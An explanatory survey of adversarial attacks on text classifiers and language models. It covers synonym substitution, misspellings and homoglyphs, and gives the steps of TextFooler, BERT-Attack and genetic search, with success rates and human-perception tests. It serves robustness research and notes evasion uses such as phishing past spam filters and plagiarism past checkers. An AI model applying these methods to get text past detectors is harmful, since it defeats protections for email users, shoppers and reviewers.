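# Synonym and character-swap attacks on text classifiers and language models, and whether human readers notice them

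## What these attacks change in a text, and what it means for a change to go unnoticed

Synonym substitution attacks and character-level attacks alter a text to make a language model give a wrong output while people still read the text as before. A synonym substitution attack replaces some words with words meant to have the same meaning. A character-level attack misspells some words by swapping, dropping, inserting or replacing characters. Researchers developed most of the well-known methods between 2018 and 2022 to attack text classifiers, which assign a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an email. The attacks now also target large language models, which write text as well as classify it.

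Such an attack works as described only if the model fails and the change neither misleads nor alerts human readers. A computer can check in a fraction of a second whether the model fails, but the effect on readers is much harder to check.

### One film review, altered in two ways

*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) gives an example of two attacks on the same review, which describes a film "graced with the kind of social texture and realism" that American teen comedies lack. A character-level attack dropped one letter, so that "graced" became "gaced". TextFooler, a synonym substitution attack, changed five of the review's 17 words: "graced" became "complied", "texture" became "textures", "realism" became "lifelike", "american" became "usa" and "teen" became "childish".

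A model computes with numbers, so software first cuts a text into tokens (characters, whole words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The simplest scheme gives every word in the vocabulary its own position in the vector. With a vocabulary of 80,000 words, each word becomes a vector of 80,000 entries, all 0 except for a single 1, and all words are equally far apart. A word embedding is a much shorter vector, often of a few hundred numbers, which a model learns from large amounts of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings. The method relies on the assumption that such words also have similar meanings, as Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*.

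The synonym and the misspelling affect this process differently. "Childish" has an embedding some distance from that of "teen", and the attack succeeds if a few such shifts together push the text across the classifier's boundary between positive and negative. "Gaced" is not in any ordinary vocabulary. A classifier that works with whole words replaces it with a placeholder for unknown words, and so loses whatever "graced" contributed to the classification. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) left letter changes out of their comparison of attacks in *Elephant in the Room* because misspelling a word against a word-based classifier amounts to replacing it with that placeholder. Many later models break an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces that are in their vocabulary. "Gaced" might then enter the model as "ga" and "ced", which is more useful than a placeholder but has little to do with the meaning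 of "graced".

### Why the invisible change of image attacks has no counterpart in text

In work on text, an adversarial example usually means an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong although the correct answer has not changed. The model under attack is called the victim model, and the change to the original text is called the perturbation. Some definitions are broader. The documentation of TextAttack, a software library for running these attacks, defines an adversarial example in *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* as an input designed to fool a machine learning model. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer a similarly broad definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, because they think what matters is that an adversary supplied the input.

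The narrower definition comes from research on images. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to the pixels of a picture could make an image classifier fail while people saw no difference. In a much-repeated case, a classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with high confidence, after someone has added faint noise to it. An image is already a grid of numbers, so a perturbation is simple addition:

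$$x' = x + \eta, \qquad f(x) = y, \qquad f(x') \neq y, \qquad \|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the original image, $y$ its correct label and $\eta$ the noise. The last condition limits the change in each pixel to at most $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, a person looking at both images side by side cannot tell which is which. The condition also keeps the correct label the same, since an image that looks just like a picture of a panda still shows a panda.

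Some papers apply the formula to text unchanged. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (Wang and Wang, 2020) defines an attack on a text classifier as the addition of a perturbation whose size stays below $\varepsilon$, so that the result is "imperceptible to humans". But a number such as 0.01 cannot be added to a word. In practice, the paper drops the size limit and uses a substitution rate, the share of words replaced. This rate caps the amount of change, but it has no direct bearing on whether a reader would notice it.

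An attacker could add noise to word embeddings, the numbers that represent words, and then look up the nearest real word. Xu and colleagues tested several attacks of this kind and found that they tended to produce incoherent text.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) states the basic difficulty, which is that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. Anyone who sees "graced" and "gaced" side by side can tell them apart, and so can a spelling checker.

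Small edits to a text can also change its correct label. Zhang and colleagues point out that deleting a negation reverses the sentiment of a sentence, whereas altering individual pixels does not turn a cat into another animal. In a subtler example from Xu and colleagues, replacing "good" with "tolerable" barely changes how a review looks but can reverse its verdict. The usual criteria for a successful attack are that the classifier fails and that the new text resembles the old. Xu and colleagues therefore add that the text must be fluent and must keep its original label. Without the label criterion, an attack could trivially succeed by replacing "amazing" with "awful", because the classifier's new answer would count as a failure even though it was correct.

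There is one exception, because computers store characters as numbered codes, and two codes can produce the same shape on the screen. Such look-alikes are called *homoglyphs*, and *Data interference* (2025) describes them as visually indistinguishable, or nearly so. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) replaced the Latin "a" in "paypal" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same, and Google Translate, at the time, turned the name into the Russian for "father". They also inserted characters that have no visible shape. The definition used for images applies to these attacks almost unchanged, and Boucher and colleagues note that one could compare pictures of the two strings pixel by pixel. They contrast this with misspellings, which leave "clear visual artifacts". Their attacks exploit the way computers encode text, so their success doesn't show that readers overlook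 a misspelling or an odd synonym.

### A goal and a list of constraints

If an invisible change is not available, something else has to separate a legitimate adversarial example from a text that has simply become a different text. Morris and colleagues propose a goal function and a list of constraints. Let $F$ be the victim model and $x$ an input that it handles correctly. The attack searches for an altered text $x_{adv}$ such that

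$$G(F, x_{adv}) = \text{true} \quad\text{and}\quad C_i(x, x_{adv}) = \text{true for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

The goal function $G$ records whether the model has failed in the way the attacker wants. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a particular wrong label. With only two labels, there is no difference. Other tasks need other goals. For machine translation, *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) proposes that the change should preserve the meaning of the source sentence but destroy the meaning of its translation.

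Each constraint $C_i$ is a yes-or-no test on the pair of texts. An altered text that meets the goal but fails a constraint does not count, and the attack must keep searching. An attack's success rate, the share of correctly handled inputs for which it finds an alteration that works, therefore depends on how strict the constraints are as well as how weak the model is. When Morris and colleagues tightened the constraints on TextFooler, its success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

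They sort the constraints into four kinds and illustrate each by altering Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" in a way that breaks that constraint.

| Constraint | An alteration that breaks it | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" | The meaning is different |
| Grammaticality | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" | The verb form is an error |
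| Overlap | "summer's" becomes "5umm3r's", and "compare" gains several stray characters | Too many characters differ |
| Non-suspicion | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" | "Gonna" beside "thee" suggests that someone has tampered with the line |

Semantics constraints are mainly meant to keep the correct answer the same. That usually works, but Morris and colleagues mention a task where it would not. If a classifier has to tell modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer. Grammaticality is separate from meaning, since the "compares" version breaks the grammar of the line but keeps its sense. It matters when the text must look competent, as with a plagiarised paper that has to get past a plagiarism checker and still read like a paper. Overlap constraints limit how many characters may differ,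 and suit attackers who are willing to misspell. Non-suspicion requires that the altered text appear unmodified, and the "gonna" version fails this test even though it has the right meaning and tolerable grammar.

An attack does not have to satisfy all four. In the classification by Morris and colleagues, synonym substitution is meant to satisfy all of them, while character substitution sacrifices grammaticality because it introduces misspellings and relies on readers to correct them as they read.

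### How software measures the constraints

An attack may try hundreds or thousands of candidate texts for a single input, too many for a panel of readers to judge. According to *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), attacks use proxy measures because manual judgements are slow and expensive. The paper divides these proxies into rules that apply before the change and limits on the distance between the old text and the new one. Typical rules forbid changing very common words, such as "the", or changing the same word twice.

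**Meaning.** The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors $p$ and $q$ with $n$ entries each,

$$\cos(p, q) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i q_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For the toy embeddings $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, the dot product is $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 4$ and the product of the lengths is $\sqrt{5} \times \sqrt{5} = 5$, so the similarity is $4/5 = 0.8$. An attack rejects any replacement word whose similarity to the original word is below a set threshold.

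Ordinary embeddings can give opposites high similarity scores because they reflect the contexts in which words appear, and words like "good" and "bad" appear in much the same contexts. Many synonym attacks therefore use counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted to push synonyms together and antonyms apart.

Comparing words one at a time misses how a replacement affects the rest of the sentence. To measure that effect, attacks use a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector of fixed length, and again take the cosine. The most common choice has been Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. Morris and colleagues report that its scores have a correlation of 0.782 with human ratings on a standard test of sentence similarity, against 0.865 for a version of the language model BERT trained for the task. A correlation of 0.782 is decent agreement on ordinary pairs of sentences,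 but it does not show that the encoder is reliable on sentences that differ by one or two deliberately chosen words.

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) shows how such a filter can miss a change in meaning. In its example, the victim model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The given sentence describes two bearded men sitting side by side. An attack changes the other sentence from two *men* who are *sitting* down to two *women* who are *standing* down, and the encoder puts the similarity of the old and new versions at 0.93. The victim model correctly changes its answer from "follows" to "contradicts". According to Morris, the similarity threshold was 0.8 in one well-known attack and 0.5 in TextFooler, so both would have accepted the new sentence as legitimate and counted the model's correct answer as an error.

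A single swap lowers the similarity score less in a longer text, so a fixed threshold is easier to meet. TextFooler deals with this by encoding only a window of 15 words around each replacement.

**Grammar.** The cheapest test is part-of-speech matching, which lets a noun replace only a noun and a verb only a verb. Tonni and colleagues list TextFooler among the attacks that use it. In their own example, all the same, TextFooler replaced the noun "realism" with the adjective "lifelike", so the check let at least one such swap through. (A program assigns the parts of speech, and programs mislabel words.)

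A grammar checker examines the whole sentence. Morris and colleagues recommend LanguageTool, an open-source proofreader with thousands of hand-written rules for English. They compare the number of errors it finds before and after the alteration, because people's original text may already contain mistakes that shouldn't be counted against the attack.

Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For words $w_1, \dots, w_N$,

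$$\text{perplexity} = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}) \right)^{-1/N}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the language model gives to each word after the words before it. If each word in a four-word sentence has a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10, as though the model had to pick each time from ten equally likely words. Replace one of the four with a word of probability 1 in 1,000, leave the other probabilities as they were, and the perplexity rises to about 32. An attack can reject texts whose perplexity is too high.

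Other measures use the same probabilities differently. Morris rejects any replacement that lowers the logarithm of a word's probability by at least 2.0, which makes the word about seven times less likely than the original. Xu and colleagues compute the log-probability of the whole sentence, adjust it so that long sentences are not penalised for their length, and take the difference between the original and the altered text. They first tried a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable sentences, but dropped it because it rated word salad as very acceptable.

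All these probabilities measure how usual the wording is. This measure overlaps with grammar, but it also penalises a rare word that a good writer chose on purpose. It rules out most misspellings, since a string like "gaced" is improbable after almost anything.

The simplest measure of overlap is the share of words changed. In the film review, the misspelling changes 1 of the 17 words (6%) and the synonyms change 5 (29%).

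Edit distance works on characters. It is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one string into another, and in the standard version, the Levenshtein distance, the permitted edits are insertion, deletion and substitution. Software builds the answer up from the beginnings of the two strings. If $D(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ characters of string $a$ and the first $j$ characters of string $b$, then

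$$D(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} D(i-1,\,j) + 1 & \text{(delete)} \\ D(i,\,j-1) + 1 & \text{(insert)} \\ D(i-1,\,j-1) + [a_i \neq b_j] & \text{(keep or substitute)} \end{cases}$$

where the square bracket is 1 if the two characters differ and 0 if they match. From "graced" to "gaced" the distance is 1, a single deletion. From "film" to "flim" it is 2. One can substitute "l" for "i" and then "i" for "l", or delete the "i" and insert it again after the "l". No single edit is enough, because an insertion or deletion would change the length of the word, and a substitution repairs only one of the two positions that differ.

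Some versions of edit distance also count a swap of neighbouring characters as one edit, which puts "flim" at distance 1 from "film". A limit of one edit per word allows this common typing slip only under these versions, so two papers that both report "one edit" may have tested different attacks.

Morris observes that because edit distance is exact, nothing can fool it in the way that "women standing" fooled the sentence encoder. But it counts only character edits, so a small distance guarantees neither that the meaning survives nor that the change is hard to see. "Firm" is one edit from "film" and is a different word, while "flim", at two edits, is plainly a slip for "film".

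Some measures borrowed from machine translation evaluation count the short sequences that two texts share. BLEU counts sequences of words, and chrF counts sequences of characters. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* reports that chrF agrees with human judgements of meaning significantly better than BLEU. Morris and colleagues consider sentence encoders closer to human judgement than such overlap counts.

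**Non-suspicion** has no accepted formula, and Tonni and colleagues remark that the field has broadly not turned it into an automatic measure. Morris and colleagues suggest showing judges a shuffled mix of real and altered texts, one at a time, and asking them to mark each as real or computer-altered. An altered text passes if the share of judges who catch it stays below a chosen limit. Tonni and colleagues think a yes-or-no answer is too coarse, and use a scale from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). One could also train a model to imitate the judges. Most attacks use none of these checks during their search, on the assumption that a text that passes the tests of meaning and grammar will also look natural.

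### Four questions behind the word "unnoticed"

Papers on these attacks often describe their changes as "imperceptible", but Morris found in 2020 that the field had no agreed meaning for the word. In work on character-level attacks, it tended to mean that a fast reader might not see the change, while in work on synonym attacks it tended to mean that the sense stayed the same, however visible the new word was. Evidence for one of these claims does not support the other.

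In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked readers separate questions to assess whether changes go unnoticed, and their definitions help clarify what a given experiment tested.

A reader has to see both versions to judge whether the meaning is kept. Morris and colleagues warn against asking only whether the two are "similar", because people may call two sentences similar when they differ by a few words, even if those words change the meaning. They prefer to ask directly whether the changes preserve the meaning.

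An altered text is valid if people who see it alone still give it the original's label. A change can preserve validity or meaning without preserving the other. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" kept the meaning, but people no longer gave the text its original label. In the film review, "childish comedies" is ruder than "teen comedies", so the meaning has shifted, but the reviewer still likes the film. An attack on a sentiment classifier must at least be valid, because if people would also change the label, the model has made no mistake.

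Suspicion is a reader's belief, on seeing only the altered text, that a computer has changed it. It differs most clearly from imperceptibility, as image researchers use the term, because the reader doesn't compare the text with the original. A visible change can therefore raise no suspicion if a person might well have written the result.

Detectability is the share of altered words that readers can point out. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured it both with and without telling readers exactly how many words had changed. Knowing the number makes the task easier and less natural.

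The misspelled review shows why suspicion and detectability need separate names. Any attentive reader can spot "gaced", so the change is easy to detect. But people often mistype, and Tonni and colleagues expect that a reader would take it for a human slip and suspect nothing further. "Complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike" is harder to explain as a human slip. A reader could also sense that something is wrong with a sentence without being able to say which word is causing the problem.

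Researchers still use one word for several of these properties. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on language models that review scientific papers, reports a test of "imperceptibility" with annotators who had experience of academic writing. They received an altered article, knew which attack method to look for, and had to highlight the paragraph that seemed most affected. They found synonym substitution difficult to spot. In the terms above, this was a test of detectability by forewarned readers. It does not show whether a reviewer with no warning would have suspected anything, or whether the altered paragraphs kept their original meaning. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) still describes research on human perception of adversarial text as limited.

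### The reader decides which constraint matters

Gilmer and colleagues approached the subject from computer security, asking what a real attacker would need, and distinguished several situations. In some, the attacker is given a particular item and must alter it so that nobody could tell it from the original, or at least so that it keeps its content. In others, the attacker may submit anything that looks like a genuine input or carries a certain content. Morris and colleagues adapted this scheme to language in their four constraints.

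One of their cases is an illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match. The person who runs the stream can crop the picture or add a large border to get it past software that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers see the border but do not mind, because they want to watch the fight, and in effect they are on the attacker's side. Morris and colleagues describe a similar case in text, where people who download a pirated PDF know that someone has altered it but do not care as long as it still means the same. Such an attack has to satisfy only the semantics constraint.

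A phishing email is the opposite case. It must pass a spam filter and then convince a recipient who may have learned in a security course to watch for clumsy wording. A fake review on a shopping site is similar. In both cases, a reader's suspicion alone can defeat the attack, even if the change leaves the text's correct label intact and no reader could name the altered word.

The setting also changes what counts as suspicious. Morris and colleagues note that a sentence which raises no eyebrows in a kindergarten pupil's homework might do so in an academic paper. By the same reasoning "gaced" would pass in a hurried comment under a film review and stand out in a published one. Some researchers go further and ask whether attackers need to hide their changes at all, the question that Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) put in the title of *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*

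## Attack experiments that replace words with synonyms

Most synonym substitution attacks work without access to the victim model's internal calculations, which researchers call a black-box setting. The attacker submits a text and receives a label and the model's confidence in each possible label. These confidence scores are enough to identify which words the model relies on and which replacements push it towards an error.

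### The common procedure

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, is a good example because most later papers compare themselves with it. It begins by ranking the words of the text. It deletes one word at a time and submits what is left to the model. If $F_Y(X)$ is the model's confidence in the correct label $Y$ for the text $X$, and $X_{\setminus w_i}$ is the text without the word $w_i$, the importance of that word is

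$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

If deleting a word changes the model's label, the attack also adds the new label's gain in confidence to that word's score. It then drops very common words such as "the" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

The attack takes the remaining words in order of importance and does the following for each:

1. It collects up to 50 words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word. This is the candidate set.
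2. It removes candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and removes those that lower the sentence encoder's similarity score too far.
4. It submits each surviving version to the model.

If any version changes the label, the attack returns the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the model's confidence the most and moves on to the next word. It fails if it runs out of words.

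In this example, which uses invented figures, a classifier labels the sentence "A charming film with a clever script" positive with a confidence of 0.95.

| Word deleted | Confidence in "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| clever | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| script | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| film | 0.94 | 0.01 |

The attack starts with "charming". Suppose its nearest neighbours are "delightful", "cute", "bewitching" and "enchantment". The part-of-speech check removes "enchantment", which is a noun. The similarity check removes "bewitching", which brings the sentence similarity down to 0.74, below a threshold of 0.80. The model's confidence is 0.93 with "delightful" and 0.66 with "cute". Neither word changes the label, so the attack keeps "cute" because it lowers the confidence more.

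The attack next replaces "clever". The confidence falls to 0.61 with "smart", 0.44 with "crafty" and 0.38 with "wily". With only two labels, anything below 0.50 means "negative", so both "crafty" and "wily" succeed. The attack returns "A cute film with a crafty script" because "crafty" has the higher sentence similarity of the two. Most people would still call that praise, although fainter than before. The attack has used 13 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions (including the common words) and five for the replacements.

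The attack largely stopped working when Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random instead of by the ranking. A classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was still 68.3% accurate on short film reviews, compared with 11.5% under the normal attack. On news articles, it was 80.8% accurate instead of 12.5%. Most of its decisions evidently depended on a handful of words.

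### Four sources of candidates

Attacks differ most in how they find replacement words. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) distinguishes four sources of these words.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, by Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), presents PWWS, an attack that takes replacement words from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. For each word, PWWS finds the synonym that lowers the model's confidence most. It then ranks the words for replacement by combining the size of that drop with the effect of removing the word altogether, as Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) explain in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*. Chiang and Lee report a success rate of 57.25% for PWWS against a BERT classifier on a test set of 7,600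 news articles.

Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, found that the thesaurus WordNet offers only between three and four substitutes per word on average, and none for "pie". They turned to HowNet, a database that describes words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning called *sememes*. Two words may replace each other if one sense of each has the same sememes, which yields 11 to 14 substitutes per word. The long list for "pie" includes cake and pizza, but also popcorn and ham.

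Some attacks use word embeddings to find replacement words. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) took a word's eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted to keep antonyms apart. A language model then selected the four that best suited the surrounding words. TextFooler uses the same kind of embeddings but considers more neighbours. A word has the same neighbours in every sentence, so a replacement may not fit the context. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example of "The restaurant service was poor", where a list of synonyms for "poor" might supply "broke".

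BAE chooses replacement words using BERT, a masked language model, which is trained to predict hidden words in text. It hides a word, takes BERT's 50 most probable guesses and filters them by part of speech and sentence similarity. The guesses fit the sentence but need not have the same meaning as the hidden word. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that if "good" is hidden in "the food was good", BERT may well propose "bad". BAE can also insert an extra word beside an existing one instead of replacing it.

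CLARE, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, can replace a word, insert one, or merge two neighbouring words into one. For a text $\tilde{x}$ with a blank in it, its candidate set is

$$\mathcal{Z} = \{\, z : p_{\text{MLM}}(z \mid \tilde{x}) > k \ \text{ and } \ \text{sim}(x, \tilde{x}_z) > \ell \,\}$$

Here $p_{\text{MLM}}$ is the masked language model's probability for the word $z$, and $\tilde{x}_z$ is the text with $z$ in the blank. The threshold $k$ controls fluency and $\ell$ controls similarity to the original $x$. CLARE finds the best change at every position, measures how each affects the victim model's confidence, and applies the most damaging changes first, without a separate step that ranks words by deletion.

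*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word visible and takes as candidate replacements the words BERT rates as probable at that position. If "cat" were blanked out in "I like the cat", the gap could just as well be filled with "dog", whereas the visible word steers BERT towards related words. This also takes less computation, because a single pass through BERT gives candidates for every position. (Chiang and Lee list BERT-Attack under blank-filling and BAE under reconstruction, but the two attacks' own papers describe the opposite. BERT-Attack does hide words, but only to rank them.) Leaving the word visible does not help BERT tell synonyms from antonyms, so the attack removes known antonyms when the task is to judge sentiment.

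In the CLARE paper, Li and colleagues ran three of these attacks against the same BERT classifier, which sorts news articles from the AG News dataset into four topics. The original articles had a perplexity of 62.8.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Added grammar errors | Perplexity | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 1.43 | 331.3 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 0.25 | 90.6 | 0.71 |
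| CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 0.17 | 86.0 | 0.76 |

The masked language models produce more fluent text. One article described a network that would "deliver live television" to mobile phones. TextFooler changed this to "doing viva television", which is gibberish, while CLARE changed it to "deliver cable television", which is fluent but false. Judges compared 300 pairs of altered articles, and 56% of responses rated CLARE's version closer in meaning to the original, against 16% for TextFooler's. On fluency and grammar, 42% preferred CLARE, 9% preferred TextFooler, and nearly half had no preference. But when judges had to assign a topic, they agreed with the original label on 68% of CLARE's articles, 70% of TextFooler's and only 71% of the unaltered ones, so this task could hardly have revealed a difference between the two attacks.

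Removing CLARE's fluency threshold $k$ raised its success rate to 95.7%, but nearly doubled perplexity and lowered similarity to 0.61. Chiang and Lee later examined how many of the candidates from each source are synonyms at all, and the results were discouraging.

### Greedy, genetic and swarm search

An attack cannot submit every possible text, because even a short list of substitutes produces too many combinations. If ten words have three substitutes each, there are four options at each position, counting the original word, and $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible texts.

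TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and BERT-Attack search greedily, which means they make the best available change at each step and never undo it. In the invented example, the attack chose "cute" before it reached "clever", so it could not test whether "delightful" with some other adjective would have worked. *Beam search* reduces this problem by keeping several partly altered texts at each step instead of one.

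A *genetic algorithm* keeps a population of altered texts. The attack by Alzantot and colleagues starts with 60 versions of the original, each with one word replaced. It scores each version by the model's confidence in the attacker's chosen wrong label. High-scoring versions are more likely to become parents, and a child takes each word at random from one parent or the other. "A cute film with a clever script" and "A charming film with a crafty script" could produce "A cute film with a crafty script". The attack then replaces one more word in the child and repeats the process. *TextAttack* (2020), the paper on the software library of that name, lists limits of 20 generations and 20% of words changed.

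Alzantot and colleagues tested their genetic attack on a small neural network that classified film reviews with 90% accuracy. The attack succeeded on 97% of reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version with the same candidate replacements succeeded on 52%. On a task where the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the genetic attack succeeded 70% of the time. The sentences it could alter in that task averaged only nine words, so it had few words to replace.

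*Particle swarm optimisation* also keeps a population, but has no parents and children. Each altered text, or particle, moves towards two targets, the best version it has found itself and the best version any particle has found. Moving means adopting some of the target's words. In the attack by Zang and colleagues, the probabilities of moving towards each target change over the $T$ rounds of the search:

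$$P_{\text{own}} = 0.8 - 0.6\,\frac{t}{T}, \qquad P_{\text{swarm}} = 0.2 + 0.6\,\frac{t}{T}$$

In early rounds ($t$ near 0) the particles mostly search independently, and in later rounds they move towards the best text found so far. The attack also replaces words at random to add variety. The probability of a random replacement falls as more words change and reaches zero once half the words differ from the original.

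Zang and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers on three datasets, combining several search methods with several sources of candidate replacement words. IMDB contains long film reviews, SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews, and SNLI contains sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from the other. The figures are attack success rates.

| Search and source of candidates | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
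|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, WordNet (PWWS) | 73.0% | 64.6% | 52.7% |
| Genetic, WordNet | 92.9% | 78.4% | 56.0% |
| Particle swarm, WordNet | 96.2% | 80.9% | 62.6% |
| Greedy, HowNet | 80.5% | 74.8% | 66.3% |
| Particle swarm, HowNet | 98.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |

On long reviews, a better search algorithm helps more than a longer list of candidate replacements. On SNLI, the longer list helps more. A greedy search with HowNet beats a particle swarm search with WordNet, probably because an eight-word sentence has few combinations to search and needs more options per word. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) compared search algorithms using the same candidates and constraints for each, and found that beam search and particle swarms had the highest success rates.

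An attack's success rate can rise without the attack getting better, as a side experiment by Zang and colleagues shows. When they loosened the constraints on the genetic attack with embeddings, its success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%. But the share of altered sentences that people still gave the original label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of sentences on which the model failed and people still chose the original label. That share was about 49% before the change and 47% after, so the looser constraints added only invalid examples.

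Population methods are also slow. The BERT-Attack paper reports that the genetic attack took 2,582 seconds (about 43 minutes) per film review, compared with 42 seconds for TextFooler and 16 for BERT-Attack. Researchers still develop genetic attacks. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents one that draws its random replacements from word embeddings to keep them closer in meaning to the original words.

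### What TextFooler and BERT-Attack did to the classifiers of their time

Jin and colleagues attacked three kinds of text classifier: BERT, WordCNN and WordLSTM. The last two are older neural networks. WordCNN looks at short runs of words, and WordLSTM reads a text word by word. They drew 1,000 test examples from each dataset. On IMDB, the attack reduced WordCNN's accuracy from 89.2% to 0.0% by changing 3.5% of the words, or seven to eight words in an average review. WordLSTM's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 0.3%.

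BERT was slightly more robust. Li and colleagues tested BERT-Attack on the same examples used for TextFooler, so the two attacks can be compared directly. Each pair of figures in the table lists TextFooler first and BERT-Attack second.

| Dataset (average words) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news articles (885) | 97.8% | 19.3% / 15.5% | 11.7% / 1.1% | 4,403 / 1,558 |
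| IMDB film reviews (215) | 90.9% | 13.6% / 11.4% | 6.1% / 4.4% | 1,134 / 454 |
| Yelp business reviews (157) | 95.6% | 6.6% / 5.1% | 12.8% / 4.1% | 743 / 273 |
| AG News (43) | 94.2% | 12.5% / 10.6% | 22.0% / 15.4% | 357 / 213 |
| SNLI, second sentence (8) | 89.4% | 4.0% / 7.4% | 18.5% / 12.4% | 60 / 16 |

Both attacks reduced BERT's accuracy to below chance on every dataset here. BERT-Attack needed fewer changes and far fewer queries. The percentage of words changed can mislead, though, because 1.1% of a long article is about ten words and 12.4% of an SNLI sentence is one. Jin and colleagues also noticed that TextFooler could easily make the classifier mistake a real news article for a fake one, but the reverse was much harder.

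In one of BERT-Attack's examples, replacing "story" with "plot" in a complaint about a television adaptation changed the classifier's prediction from negative to positive. In another, replacing "highly" with "inordinately" in "I highly recommend it" changed the prediction from positive to negative. The first replacement would be hard for any reader to object to, but "I inordinately recommend it" is odd English.

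Success rates from different papers are not comparable. In the table, TextFooler fooled the AG News classifier on about 87% of the articles it had classified correctly, but in the CLARE experiments the figure was 56.1%. The two experiments used separately trained classifiers and different test articles, and may have used different constraint settings. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that on four sets of reviews, BAE lowered BERT's accuracy less than TextFooler did when BAE could only replace words. On Amazon product reviews, for instance, accuracy fell to 36% under BAE and 30% under TextFooler. BAE did clearly better than TextFooler only when it could also insert words, which lowered accuracy on the Amazon reviews to 14%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that replacements predicted by BERT work poorly against a classifier built from BERT because both models process words in much the same way.

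#### The small human checks in these papers

Each paper includes a test with people. The TextFooler test used 100 altered film review sentences and 100 altered SNLI pairs. Each task had two judges, all native speakers with a university education. Their labels for the altered and original versions matched for 92% of the film review sentences and 85% of the SNLI pairs. On a five-point scale for grammar, the altered film review sentences scored 4.01 and the originals 4.22, while the altered SNLI sentences scored 4.27 and the originals 4.50. When the judges saw both versions, they mostly called them similar in meaning.

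In BERT-Attack, three annotators labelled 100 original and 100 altered texts per dataset. On IMDB, they labelled 91% of the original reviews correctly and 85% of the altered ones. On MNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, their accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to the words that the two sentences of a pair often share, because changing a shared word in only one sentence confuses people. Whatever the cause, the drop means that a good part of the classifier's "errors" on this task were not errors, so its accuracy of 7.9% to 11.9% after the attack overstates the failure.

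The 20 volunteers in the study by Alzantot and colleagues gave altered film reviews the original label 92.3% of the time. They rated the difference between original and altered reviews at 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Alzantot and colleagues call the perceived difference small, although 2.23 is near the scale's midpoint of 2.5. Ren and colleagues similarly describe the changes PWWS makes as "hard for humans to perceive".

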